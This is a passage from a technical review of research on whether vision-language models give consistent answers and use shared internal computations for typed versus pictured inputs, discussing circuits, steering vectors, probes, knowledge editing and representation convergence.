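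The published figures rarely list individual mistakes, but some can be worked out. Mistral-Small failed 27 of the 150 equation puzzles in every form, and gave the same wrong answer each time on only three of them. InternVL3-14B failed 17 in every form and repeated its wrong answer on one. These failures look more like slips at different points in a long calculation than like one repeated misunderstanding. GPT-5-mini failed about 2.6 percent of the GSM-Symbolic word problems in every form, but gave the same wrong answer all three times on roughly half of those. These repeated errors are better evidence of something in common across the forms than the other 90 percent of its score, though a mistake in the answer key would produce the same pattern.

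GPT-4V scored 92 percent for consistency on math word problems, meaning that 46 of its 50 pairs of answers were counted as matching. It solved 20 problems as text and 18 as images, so at most 18 of the matches were right answers and at least 28 were wrong. It got no more than 30 problems wrong in both formats. If it gave the same wrong number on nearly all of these, that would be striking evidence of shared processing in a model that Zhang and colleagues describe as reasoning separately in each modality. But the score could be the same if Zhang and colleagues counted two different wrong answers as consistent, as they did in their earlier study. Their definition requires identical answers, and the summary figures don't show whether they applied it strictly here.

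Matching mistakes can also come from a model whose answers don't depend on the question. DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny had a consistency score of 20.3 percent on GSM-Symbolic but solved only about 0.2 percent of the problems in all three forms, so nearly all of its matching answers were wrong. It may have been giving a default answer. When asked to transcribe the equation puzzles, it copied the example from its instructions instead, and Fu and colleagues saw several open models give the same answer whatever the input. Researchers who use matching mistakes as evidence should therefore check that the mistakes differ from question to question.

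### Repeating the same question

To separate chance variation from the effect of modality, a researcher has to ask both the typed and the pictured version of a question more than once, then compare how often answers agree within each version with how often they agree between the two.

Let P(x) be the probability that the model gives answer x to the typed question, and Q(x) the probability that it gives x to the picture. Two typed runs match with probability ΣP(x)², two image runs with ΣQ(x)², and one of each with ΣP(x)Q(x). These are related by

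½[ΣP(x)² + ΣQ(x)²] − ΣP(x)Q(x) = ½Σ[P(x) − Q(x)]²

The right-hand side can't be negative, and it is zero only if the model gives each answer the same probability in both modalities. The average of the two repeat rates is therefore the agreement to expect if modality made no difference, and any shortfall from that average is the effect of modality.

The model in the earlier example gives 5, −9 and a third answer probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 for the typed equation, and 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05 for the picture. If it samples its answers, two typed runs match 90.4 percent of the time and two image runs 46.5 percent, for an average of 68.4. A typed run and an image run match 53.6 percent of the time. Without repeated runs in each format, a researcher might attribute all 46 points of disagreement to the modality. With them, the researcher can attribute about 32 points to sampling noise and 15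 to the difference between the two sets of probabilities. The noise is also informative because it is greater for the picture, where the model is much less certain.

Setting the temperature to zero, as van Sprang and colleagues did where they could, removes most of this randomness but not the sensitivity to spacing and punctuation. They could not set the temperature for GPT-5-mini, and they report no repeated runs in the same modality. GPT-5-mini's answers differed on 12 equation puzzles, and some of them might also have differed if the researchers had given the model the same text three times.

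## Whether the same answer comes from the same computation

Repeating a question shows how much of a disagreement is noise, but not how a model produced matching answers. To learn that, researchers have to examine and change the model's internal activity, which they can do only with open models. Nikankin and colleagues made the most direct comparison of this kind between text and images. They found that models mostly use different components for the two, but that some of these components do the same job.

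### Finding the circuits

They gave models five tasks, each in a text and an image version:

- Counting: how many trees there are in a list of seven objects, or in a picture of them.
- Arithmetic: a calculation with two numbers, either typed or shown in large black type on a white background.
- Colour ordering: the colour of, say, the third of four objects in a row.
- Factual recall: a fact about a person or landmark, such as which sport an athlete plays, given a name or a photograph.
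- Sentiment: whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral, given a caption or a picture.

The question itself was always typed. Only the material it referred to, which the researchers call the data, changed form.

The three models, Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B, usually did better with text than with pictures. Qwen2-VL-7B, for example, got 99.2 percent of the typed calculations right and 67.6 percent of the pictured ones. Pixtral-12B was an exception on two tasks, including counting, where it was right 49.3 percent of the time with lists and 66.1 percent with pictures.

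To find the components that matter for a task, the researchers paired each prompt with another that had a different answer. Suppose the first prompt lists two trees and the second lists three. A researcher could record one component's activity on the second prompt, insert it into a run on the first, and measure how much the model's preference for 2 over 3 weakens. But each neuron or attention head counts as a separate component at each position in the prompt, so there are too many to test one at a time. The researchers instead estimated all the effects together from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each component.

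The researchers then ranked the components and looked for the smallest group of top-ranked ones with a circuit faithfulness above 80 percent. They gave every component outside the group the activity it had on the prompt with the other answer, so it could no longer help the model reach the right answer. They used three quarters of the prompts to find the circuits and the rest to check them. The text circuits contained 7 percent of the model's components on average and the image circuits 15 percent, partly because an image takes up more positions than a short text.

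The overlap between two circuits is the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in either. If two circuits have 100 components each and share 30, they contain 170 different components in total, so their overlap is 18 percent. The researchers rescaled this measure so that randomly chosen circuits of the same sizes would score 0.

### Exchanging the parts

Two circuits that share few components may still work the same way, because different components can do the same job. The researchers therefore split each circuit into three parts, which handle the data, the question and the final position, where the model generates its answer. They replaced the text circuit's question components with those from the image circuit and measured how well the hybrid did on typed prompts. They also did the reverse, and repeated the exchange for the other two parts. For comparison, they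 replaced each part with the same number of randomly chosen components.

| Part of the circuit | Overlap between text and image | Result of exchanging the part |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Near 0% | Circuit faithfulness falls to about the level of random components |
| Question | 12% | Little loss |
| Answer | 38% | Little loss |

The two circuits share more at the answer than the overlap of 38 percent suggests, because circuits of equal size with that overlap have more than half of their components in common. Circuits of unequal size can't reach 100 percent. A circuit that lies wholly inside another twice its size has an overlap of 50 percent, and the rescaling does not correct for this. Neither point changes the result for the data, where the two circuits have almost nothing in common and can't replace each other.

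The question components are interchangeable, which is partly to be expected because the question was typed in both versions. But these components also have to use information about the list or picture, which moves from the data positions to later ones before the model answers. In Zhang and colleagues' test of GPT-4V, the question was inside the picture too, so more of the computation might have differed between the two versions.

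The experiment also compares circuits for whole tasks, not individual answers. It found Qwen2-VL-7B's counting circuits using 1,524 typed lists and 383 pictures, so they describe how the model usually counts in each format. The computations behind a particular pair of matching answers might be more or less alike than the average.

### Three levels of description

Nikankin and colleagues took inspiration from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels for describing a system that processes information. The computational level describes what the system works out, the algorithmic level describes the steps and representations it uses, and the implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps. A pocket calculator and a person with a pencil can both add 56 and 14, but they have different parts and probably use different steps.

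The claim that a model uses "the same process" for typed and pictured sums can be true at one level and false at another:

| Level | Is it the same for text and images? |
|---|---|
| Computational: what the model works out | Yes, if it adds the numbers in both cases |
| Algorithmic: steps and representations | Not when it reads the numbers, but possibly when it handles the question and produces the answer |
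| Implementation: neurons and attention heads | Mostly not |

Overlap describes implementation, and different components can implement the same algorithm, just as a program can run the same steps on two different chips. An overlap of 18 percent is therefore compatible with a single algorithm. Exchanging components provides only coarse evidence about the algorithm. It shows that one set can do another's job well enough to preserve the answer, but the two sets may take different steps. To find out whether the question components take the same steps for text and images, researchers would have to divide them further and exchange smaller parts.

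Zhang and colleagues wrote of "the same internal reasoning" without specifying a level. They concluded that GPT-4V reasons separately in each modality, which would fit the implementation that Nikankin and colleagues found in other models but fits the results of the exchange less well. Those results are closer to Lau and colleagues' account, in which one capable reasoning process receives pictures in a form it can't fully use.

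Which level matters depends on what someone wants to know. Predicting whether a model will fail on fractions requires knowing its algorithm, but not which neurons carry it out. The neurons do matter to a developer who wants to remove a dangerous ability by disabling the ones responsible for it. If the developer finds those neurons using typed prompts, and the model uses others for pictures, it may still have the ability when given pictures. A high consistency score before the change would not reveal this risk.

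### Feeding later representations back

If the main difference lies in how models read the data, changing that step should improve their answers to questions about pictures. Nikankin and colleagues first compared the vectors for each picture with those for the matching text, layer by layer, by averaging each image vector's similarity to its closest text vector. The two sets became more alike in deeper layers, but mostly too late to help, because the later positions in the prompt had already received the necessary information.

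The researchers therefore ran each picture through the model twice. On the first run, they recorded the image vectors from later layers, where these were more similar to text. On the second, they inserted those vectors into earlier layers and let the model continue from there. Without any training, this raised accuracy on the image tasks by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about 32 percent of the gap between images and text.

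The gains were uneven. Pixtral-12B improved by 17.8 points on sentiment, while the other 14 combinations of model and task improved by about 3.7 points on average. Factual recall improved by 0.3 to 2.4 points. The researchers report results for the best-performing choice of layers in each combination, which tends to overstate the benefit. Feeding the vectors back more than once lowered accuracy in all but one case. A single pass also raised the three models' accuracy by 3.2 to 4.6 points on 3,000 questions from a standard collection about photographs, so the effect isn't confined to the five tasks.

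The second run also puts the image vectors through some layers again, and this extra computation might explain the improvement. The researchers repeated the procedure with the typed versions as a control, since their vectors already resemble text. The gain was smaller than for images in roughly 79 percent of cases. This supports their explanation, but the comparison is not entirely fair, because text accuracy was already above 97 percent in five of the 15 combinations and could hardly rise. In factual recall, two of the models gained more from the control than from the repair in over half of the settings. Similarity to text therefore probably explains part of the gap, but about two thirds of it remained.

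### Answers that survive while representations move

A model's representations can change even when its answer and the modality stay the same. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about images. They made about 24 altered versions of each image by shifting, cropping, shrinking or rotating it, or by adding a label, such as "Answer is B", that named an option the model had not chosen.

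| Model | Accuracy on original images | Answers changed by a label | Images with at least one changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 61.7% | 19.2% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 65.4% | 27.0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.7% | 19.6% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 44.1% | 34.3% | 54.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 33.0% | 7.6% | 19.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 55.9% | 8.7% | 25.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 47.0% | 20.3% | 47.1% |
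| Gemma-3-12B | 53.0% | 31.6% | 67.1% |

Most answers survived any single alteration. For Qwen3-VL-2B, only 7.9 percent of the altered images led to a different answer, although 37.6 percent of the originals had at least one version that did. Shifting an image by a few pixels changed 6.2 percent of answers and rotating it by 30 degrees changed 12.2 percent. Larger models were usually more accurate but no more stable. (The low accuracy of the 32B model may be due to the scoring method, which compared the probabilities of the listed options.)

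The researchers measured how far the representations moved by comparing vectors from the model's final layer before and after each change. They expressed the distance as a percentage of the typical distance between the vectors of two unrelated images. For Qwen3-VL-2B, the vectors moved by 4.1 percent of that distance when the image was shifted, 8.8 percent when it was rotated, and 77.7 percent when a label was added.

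The last figure, the most striking, is also the least representative because it comes from the average vector over an answer that the model wrote in its own words. A change of wording increases this figure even if the meaning stays the same. When the model had to choose from listed options, a label moved its answer vectors much less. By the same free-text measure, a label moved Gemma-3-4B's vectors by about 18 percent of the distance between unrelated images, and Gemma-3-12B's by about 21 percent.

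Wani and colleagues also average these distances over all altered images, including those where the answer changed. They give no separate figure for unchanged answers, which are the subject of the title's claim. A rough calculation suggests that the changed answers don't account for the result. If the 19.2 percent of cases in which a label changed Qwen3-VL-2B's answer had all moved as far as an unrelated image, the rest would still have moved by about 72 percent of that distance on average. But this calculation combines the rate of changed answers from one way of answering with distances from another.

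One measure captures how abruptly the vectors differ between neighbouring patches of an image. Adding a label changed this measure by −33.9 on average, and by −34.3 in the cases where the answer changed. Adding a label therefore reorganised the patch vectors about as much when the answer stayed the same as when it changed.

Even so, a change in representation is weak evidence of a different computation. If someone tilts a picture of an equation, some of the model's vectors ought to change, but the model may represent the tilt and still solve the equation exactly as before. A label reading "Answer is B" also adds new information, which a good model should represent but not use to choose its answer. The study shows that stable answers don't imply stable representations, at least on average, but it doesn't show that the model reached those answers by a different method. It also compares images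 only with other images. Text and images start from different vectors, so a distance between them would not by itself reveal two methods.

### The same fact in two languages

A better way to tell whether two answers depend on something shared is to change what one answer depends on and see whether the other changes too. Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024), in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, did this with languages instead of modalities. Suppose a model can complete "Mozart was born in the city of" with Salzburg in both English and Hindi. The researchers would edit the model's parameters until it named a wrong city in English, and then ask in Hindi. If the model gave the same wrong city in Hindi, the two languages would seem to share one stored fact. If it still answered Salzburg, its Hindi answer would seem to depend on something the edit had not changed.

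The researchers collected about 35,000 facts in 13 languages and edited 500 known facts in each language. Their main editing method, MEMIT, makes small changes to parameters in several middle layers, where earlier research had located much of a model's factual knowledge. Two other methods produced similar patterns, with a correlation of 0.87.

Consistent answers across languages were much more common than shared computation. When BLOOM-7B, a multilingual model, got a fact right in one language, it also got it right in a language with a different script 36 percent of the time on average. An edit to a fact in one language carried over to the other only 8.4 percent of the time. Languages with the same script shared more. Within a script, Mistral-7B's answers were consistent 54.7 percent of the time, and edits carried over 37.6 percent of the time.

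These numbers somewhat overstate the gap in BLOOM-7B, because the researchers edited facts that the model knew in the first language, and it didn't know many of them in the second. If every edit that carried over concerned a fact the model knew in both languages, the rate among those facts would be about 23 percent. But the two measures could also disagree. Models were more consistent between Cyrillic-script and Latin-script languages than among Cyrillic-script languages, yet edits carried over better among the Cyrillic-script ones. An auditor who ranked pairs of languages by consistency would therefore have misjudged which pairs shared more.

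An edit made in English may fail to carry over to another language even if the model has only one copy of the fact, because the edit may have changed only how the English wording leads to that fact. Ifergan and colleagues acknowledge that there may be several ways to change an answer, and that these might spread differently between languages. Editing is still a stricter test of sharing than comparing answers, because a model with two separate copies of a true fact would always pass the comparison.

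*Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) applied the same idea to models that produce both text and images. Edits to facts succeeded about 92 percent of the time when the models answered in text, but at best 18.5 percent of the generated images showed the new fact. Having a model recall the edited fact in text before drawing raised that share by up to 18.6 points. In some cases, then, the model could evidently draw the edited fact, but only after recalling it in text. GPT-4V likewise did better on table sums when it described the picture first, though drawing a fact and reading one from a picture are different tasks.

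Similar representations don't guarantee matching answers either. Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, took English sentences such as "Paris is the capital of" and replaced the name with its equivalent in another language. In larger models, the internal vectors for the two versions were often more alike, but the answers were not correspondingly more consistent. The researchers suggest that similar representations may be necessary for consistency but not sufficient. They also copied the activity of selected neurons from the all-English version into the mixed one, which made the answers more consistent in a small Llama 3 model but not in a larger one.

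### Evidence of shared representations

Other intervention experiments have shown that text and images do share some internal signals. In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) gave models five typed examples of a task, such as "Greece : Athens" for naming a country's capital. After a model reads the examples, its internal vector at the position just before the next answer summarises the task. The researchers inserted this "task vector" into a run on an image, with no instructions, and checked whether the model performed the task.

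| Model | Image alone | Typed examples in the prompt | Task vector from typed examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 0% | 18% | 32% |
| Mantis-Fuyu | 0% | 9% | 31% |
| Idefics2 | 1% | 18% | 51% |

These are average accuracies over six tasks. Always giving the most common answer from the examples would have scored 14 percent. Using the vector worked better than putting the examples it came from in the prompt, because models that saw the examples often just described the picture. Vectors from the text-only language models behind LLaVA-v1.5 and Idefics2 worked slightly better, at 37 and 52 percent. The multimodal models could evidently take a function that the language models had learned from text and apply it to images.

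Luo and colleagues tested old models on tasks that require recalling only a word or two, but their result fits the circuits that Nikankin and colleagues found. A task vector represents the question, and the components that process the question were interchangeable in those circuits. The vectors for image content and text content were separate in Luo and colleagues' models, as were the components that process the data in the circuits.

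More recent experiments suggest that models share some of the content too. Many use a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to a model's activity to push it towards a concept. In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) derived such vectors from a text-only language model and added them to the multimodal model built on it. This raised the multimodal model's accuracy on questions about images by up to 7.3 percent for spatial relations and 3.3 percent for counting.

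Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, tested whether a concept learned from text can replace its visual counterpart. They used Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and Ministral-3-8B, and proceeded as follows:

1. They gave each model stories about six emotions and averaged its activity for each emotion.
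2. They subtracted what the six averages had in common, leaving a vector for each emotion.
3. They did the same with pictures of faces and emotional scenes.
4. While the model looked at a new face, they added one of these vectors at every image position and measured how its judgement of the emotion changed.

In Qwen3-VL-8B, adding an image-derived vector raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by 4.96, which multiplies its probability by roughly 140, and lowered the log-probabilities of the other five emotions. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. Vectors derived from stories had similar effects in all three models, even though they pointed in fairly different directions from the image-derived ones (cosine similarity of 0.15 to 0.31). A researcher who measured only similarity might have concluded that the model represents happy stories and happy faces separately.

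Steering can make a model respond to a direction that it rarely uses on its own. Xing and colleagues therefore also removed the emotion directions from Qwen3-VL-8B's activity. This impaired its recognition of emotions much more than removing random directions did, so the model appears to use the emotion directions even without steering. Steering changed the model's judgement of the emotion in 47 percent of photographs on average, but its judgement of the person's gender in only 2 percent.

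*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) offers a geometric explanation of how a model can represent text and images separately and still share structure between them. The paper studies models that generate both text and images with the same parameters. In one of them, UniAR, the average vector for happy images was more than ten times closer to the one for sad images than to the one for happy sentences. Yet the step from sad to happy pointed in a similar direction for images and sentences, with a cosine similarity of 0.47. A later layer could therefore respond to that direction even if the text and image vectors were never close together.

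They tested eight such contrasts, including young and old, clean and dirty, and near and far. In UniAR's middle layers, text-derived vectors had 84 percent as much effect on images as image-derived ones, and image-derived vectors had 74 percent as much effect on text as text-derived ones. Left and right failed to transfer, but their vectors barely worked within a single modality either, so that failure is weak evidence against sharing between modalities. Similar directions only partly explain transfer. The near–far vectors transferred well on average across the three models, although in UniAR the text and image versions were almost unrelated in direction. These experiments tested what models write and draw, and transfer may differ when a model answers questions about an image.

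*Through the LENS* (2026) reports that steering effects transfer between text and image tokens, but *Line of Sight* (2025) found some text-based steering vectors ineffective on images. Whether a vector transfers seems to depend on how it was derived, so one failed transfer can't show that a model represents a concept separately for text and images.

These results do not necessarily conflict with the exchange of circuit parts, because the two experiments intervened on different things. Nikankin and colleagues could not replace the components that build a representation from a picture with those that build one from a text. Xing and colleagues changed the representation itself, adding a vector from text at the image positions about two thirds of the way through the model, and this changed the answer. Separate components could produce vectors that later layers interpret in partly the same way.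 Nikankin and colleagues' measurements give this some support, since image vectors became more like text in the deeper layers.

However, emotions and task instructions are single concepts, whereas solving an equation takes several steps. A stricter test would swap an intermediate result between formats. To solve 2x + 4 = |−17 + 3|, a model might first represent the right-hand side as 14. A researcher could take the corresponding representation from the model's run on a picture of an equation whose right-hand side is 10, and insert it into the run on the typed equation. If the answer changed from 5 to 3, and similar swaps worked in both directions for many equations, the typed and pictured versions would share at least that step of the calculation.

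## What a disagreement reveals about the process

If a model reliably gives one answer to the typed equation and another to a picture of it, the two runs must have diverged somewhere between the input and the answer. Van Sprang and colleagues suggest that this inconsistency arises from the modality gap, the separation between a model's text and image representations.

### Similar representations and consistent answers

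To test this idea, they took 1,000 items from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They gave open models each item as a photograph, as a typed word and as a picture of the written word. The prompts asked a model to describe the main object or repeat the word, so that it would be about to produce the same response each time. They then calculated a similarity score:

1. Average the vectors of all the image tokens into one vector, and do the same for the text tokens.
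2. For each photograph, find the word whose average vector has the highest cosine similarity to the photograph's.
3. Count the share of photographs for which this is the right word.
4. Repeat this at every layer and keep the highest share.

The researchers also matched words to photographs, and ran the test with pictures of written words instead of photographs. Models with higher similarity scores tended to give more consistent answers on REST.

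However, the score doesn't quite measure how far apart a model keeps text and images, which is what the explanation is about. Suppose a model represents the typed words "cat" and "dog" as (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and photographs of the two animals as (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10). The photographs have a cosine similarity of 0.99 with each other and at most 0.10 with either word, so images and text lie far apart. But each photograph is still closer to the matching word (0.10) than to the other word (0), so the model gets a perfect score. The correlation therefore links consistency to how well a model matches individual items.

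The correlation also doesn't show that better matching causes consistency. REST includes only 11 open models, from six families, and greater general ability may produce both more similar representations and more consistent answers. Van Sprang and colleagues found that models with high scores on MMMU, a general exam with images, also tend to score well on REST. Choosing the best layer adds another uncertainty, because a model may represent a photograph and a word similarly at layer 12 without that similarity affecting later layers. And comparing models can't explain why a single model gives inconsistent answers about one equation but not the next.

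The researchers changed nothing inside the models, and they leave the question of causation to future work. They suggest training a model to make its representations more similar and checking whether its answers become more consistent. In the closest experiment so far, Nikankin and colleagues fed later image vectors back into earlier layers. This closed about a third of the accuracy gap, so the image representations probably cause part of it.

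### Disagreements with other causes

Some disagreements seem to depend on whether the model works through the problem. *Reading, Not Thinking* found that most models wrote responses 8.6 to 85 times shorter when they received a question as an image rather than as text. Its analysis of more than 5,000 errors found that calculation and formatting mistakes were more common with images, but conceptual and reasoning mistakes were not.

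Qwen2.5-VL-32B solved 95.1 percent of a set of math word problems as text, and 94.9 percent when both the problem and the instructions were in a picture. When the problem was in a picture and the instructions were typed, it solved 4.5 percent. The typed instructions probably affected whether the model wrote out the steps. If it had been representing pictured problems in a form it couldn't use, it should have failed in both picture conditions.

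The researchers also raised accuracy on images to match or exceed accuracy on text. They collected the reasoning that a model wrote for typed problems and trained the same model to produce it when shown pictures of those problems. This training adjusted only the language model, so the encoder must already have been supplying most of what the model needed. Skipped steps probably don't explain all of the disagreement on REST, though, because van Sprang and colleagues told every model to work step by step.

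If one persistent separation between text and images caused most disagreements, a model with a large gap between its text and image accuracy on one benchmark should tend to have a large gap on others. *TokenSwap* compared eight models on its own benchmark and on SEAM. The models' accuracies on the two benchmarks were strongly correlated (0.81 for text and 0.91 for images), but the sizes of their gaps were not (−0.03). Eight models are too few to settle the matter, but the result suggests that the two benchmarks expose different problems. In *TokenSwap*, much of the problem was recognising objects. The gap shrank substantially when pictures of the written words replaced the natural images.

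### Two signals inside the model

Cho and Park checked for disagreement question by question in three open models that accept audio, images and text: Qwen2.5-Omni, Gemma-4-E4B and MiniCPM-o 4.5. They used two task families from XModBench, with 465 questions on spatial relations and 1,350 on external knowledge. Each model received every question once with audio and once with an image, and chose from the same four options in the same order. Its two answers differed on 23 to 70 percent of the questions, depending on the model and the task. Two random guesses would differ 75 percent of the time, so the models may often have been guessing where disagreement was highest.

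The analysis had three steps:

1. They recorded the model's representation at the position where it was about to produce the answer letter.
2. They trained a probe to predict the letter from this representation. Choosing among four letters takes only three directions, because raising all four scores equally doesn't change the choice. They call the space that these directions span the Answer Subspace.
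3. They removed the answer directions from the representations and trained another probe on what remained of both runs, to predict whether the two answers differed. They kept the two most informative directions.

In the final layer, the answer directions identified the letter the model chose 94 to 99.7 percent of the time. When the researchers shuffled the options, these directions still tracked whichever letter the model then chose. The disagreement directions were much less informative. Their accuracy, averaged over agreeing and disagreeing questions, was 64 to 72 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

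The shuffling also showed that some answers were unstable. On the spatial questions, Gemma-4-E4B kept the same answer in only 37 percent of cases after that answer's letter changed. Some of the model's disagreements between audio and images may therefore have had little to do with modality.

Cho and Park conclude that the information that predicts disagreement lies mainly outside the answer directions. This is true only of information that a linear probe can read, since comparing the two answer letters is enough to show whether they differ. A linear probe can't make that comparison, because it only adds up weighted evidence from the two runs and checks whether the total passes a threshold. The disagreement directions therefore contain something other than the two answers, such as a sign that the question was hard.

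### Predicting a disagreement and causing one

To test whether either signal affects the answer, the researchers added a vector to the representation about three quarters of the way through the network. The vector along the answer directions pointed from the current letter towards the next one. The vector along the disagreement directions pointed from typical agreeing questions towards typical disagreeing ones. As a control, they shifted the representation along two random directions.

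For each condition, they then took 60 questions on which the audio and image answers agreed and applied the answer shift to one run or both. The table shows the results for the largest shift, 40 times the standard deviation of the representations along the chosen directions.

| Model and task | Answers changed, answer shift | Answers changed, disagreement shift | Answers changed, random shift | New disagreements, one run shifted | New disagreements, both shifted |
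|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, external | 98% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 98% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, spatial | 89.5% | 2.5% | 1% | 83% | 23% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, external | 98% | 0% | 1% | 95% | 8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, spatial | 82.5% | 5% | 9% | 77% | 25% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5, external | 100% | 1.5% | 1% | 100% | 10% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5, spatial | 99.5% | 3% | 1.5% | 100% | 7% |

The disagreement directions help predict which answers will differ, but shifting them had no more effect than shifting random directions. A hard or ambiguous question could leave a trace in the model's activity and also make its answers more likely to differ, without the trace influencing either answer. Cho and Park acknowledge that difficulty may explain part of their signal. The probe also can't give advance warning of a disagreement, because it needs the activity from both runs.

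*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes other ways in which a probe can succeed without finding a cause. The probe may detect something correlated with the property of interest, such as word frequency when the property is part of speech, or it may be flexible enough to fit noise. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found both probe success without a cause and the reverse in vision models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the vectors at the objects' positions, but replacing those vectors no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the vectors at those positions changed the answer, although probes could read little about the count from them.

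The way a probe is fitted also affects which directions it finds. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that probes fitted only for accuracy can find directions that predict a property well but do not have the expected effect when researchers intervene on them. Probes selected for their effect pointed in directions along which the activity varied a lot. Activity varies little along the disagreement directions. For Qwen2.5-Omni on the external-knowledge questions, its standard deviation was 0.84 along these directions, compared with 7.24 along the answer directions. A differently fitted probe might find a signal that both predicts disagreement and affects the answer.

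This difference in variation also complicates the comparison in the table. In the same example, a shift of 40 standard deviations is about 290 units along the answer directions but only 34 along the disagreement directions. Shifting by 36 units along the answer directions changed 9 percent of answers, while shifting by 34 along the disagreement directions changed 1.5 percent. The answer directions still had more effect, but the difference is far smaller than the table's 98 percent against 1.5 percent.

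Shifts of 40 standard deviations also take a model far outside its normal range. At 2 standard deviations, the answer shift changed only 2 to 11 percent of answers. Erasing the answer directions changed at most 9 of 240 answers. The models could evidently still reach the same answer without them, perhaps because the information was available elsewhere. *Decodability is Not Causality* describes earlier work that erased information in this way and found that how easily a probe can read information need not match how much a model relies on it.

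Because the audio and image versions are separate runs, a shift that changes nearly every answer must make nearly every matching pair disagree when it is applied to only one of the two. Shifting both runs was more informative because it created so few disagreements. Both answers usually moved to the same new letter, so a given direction seems to stand for the same letter whether the question came with audio or an image. This fits Nikankin and colleagues' finding that the components that produce the answer are largely interchangeable between text and images.

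None of this shows how disagreements arise when nobody interferes. Altering one of two answers makes them disagree, but answers that disagree on their own may do so because of an earlier error. For example, a model might misrecognise a sound early on and then process it exactly as it would process an image of the object it wrongly identified. Cho and Park found that naturally differing answers lie further apart along the answer directions, but this is expected because those directions encode the letters.

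In their measurements, when the answers to a question differed, the letter that the probe read typically stopped changing 50 to 63 percent of the way through the network, so the cause probably lies at or before that depth. To find it, a researcher could take a question where the image and audio answers naturally disagree and copy activity from the image run into the audio run, one layer at a time. The earliest layer at which copying makes the answers match would help show where the runs diverged.

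### Whether the modalities will converge

If some disagreements arise because models represent text and images differently, larger models might have fewer of them. In "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they grow and learn from more data, whatever modality they learn from.

Huh and colleagues tested the hypothesis on 1,024 images with captions. For each image, they used a vision model to find the ten most similar images and a language model to find the ten captions most similar to its own. They then counted how many of these neighbours belonged to the same image–caption pairs. Stronger language models shared more neighbours with the vision model.

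Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with many more pairs. For one vision model and one language model, the average overlap was 13.5 percent with 1,024 pairs and 0.8 percent with 15 million. In a small collection, both models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. In a large one, a vision model may match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption with one about the same make of car. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details differently. The test by van Sprang and colleagues used only 1,000 items, so broad agreement may be enough for a good score.

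Researchers disagree about how much models converge. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Koepke and colleagues, 2026) found that most signs of overall convergence disappear after correcting for network size, while similarity between close neighbours remains. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), You, Jang and colleagues reply that models do converge on which items are related, both locally and overall, but much less on the exact distances between items.

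Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, argue that some of the difference will persist at any scale, because images and language carry different information. One of their tests uses analogies. If king is to queen as man is to woman, the vectors should satisfy

v(king) − v(queen) = v(man) − v(woman)

They proved that a linear map can carry every concept from one set of representations to another only if every such relation in the first set also holds in the second. They then collected images for 746 concepts from a standard set of text analogies and tested 15,455 analogies. Every text model placed the right concept among its ten best guesses more than 75 percent of the time, while every vision model did so less than 45 percent.

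Some of the concepts are hard to show in a picture, such as "smartest", "unreasonable" and the country of Oman. The proof also concerns exact relations, whereas real representations satisfy analogies only roughly. The test therefore gives stronger support to the claim that vision and language organise concepts differently than to the claim that no useful map between them exists. It also has limited relevance to the equation, because a picture of an equation contains the same equation, whereas a photograph of a zebra contains details that the word "zebra" leaves out. Even a permanent difference between photographs and language would not make disagreement about the equation inevitable.

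Their experiment with missing concepts is stronger evidence because it changes the training. They built versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model, from a vision model and a language model that had each already learned certain concepts, such as zebras. They removed those concepts from the paired images and text used to connect the two. Concepts learned separately by both models often did not carry over to the combined models, which named the missing concepts in 21.5 percent of test images, compared with 87.3 percent after training on the full data. One combined model described a zebra as a "black and white striped giraffe".

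Gideoni and colleagues also trained 37 LLaVA models with different vision encoders. Models whose vision and language representations shared more neighbours did better on four benchmarks of simple visual failures, such as counting the legs of a three-legged chicken. The relationship was almost absent on two benchmarks that depend more on reasoning, which they take as evidence that the better-aligned encoders were not simply better overall. But 26 of the encoders had been fine-tuned for other purposes, including detecting watermarks and reading chest X-rays. This fine-tuning could have damaged both their general vision and their similarity to language.

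They acknowledge they haven't shown that repairing the representations would reduce failures. They also cite van Sprang and colleagues as showing that some inconsistencies "likely arise due to representational misalignment", although that study found only a correlation. Their results are evidence against full convergence but are compatible with partial convergence, which they consider likely.

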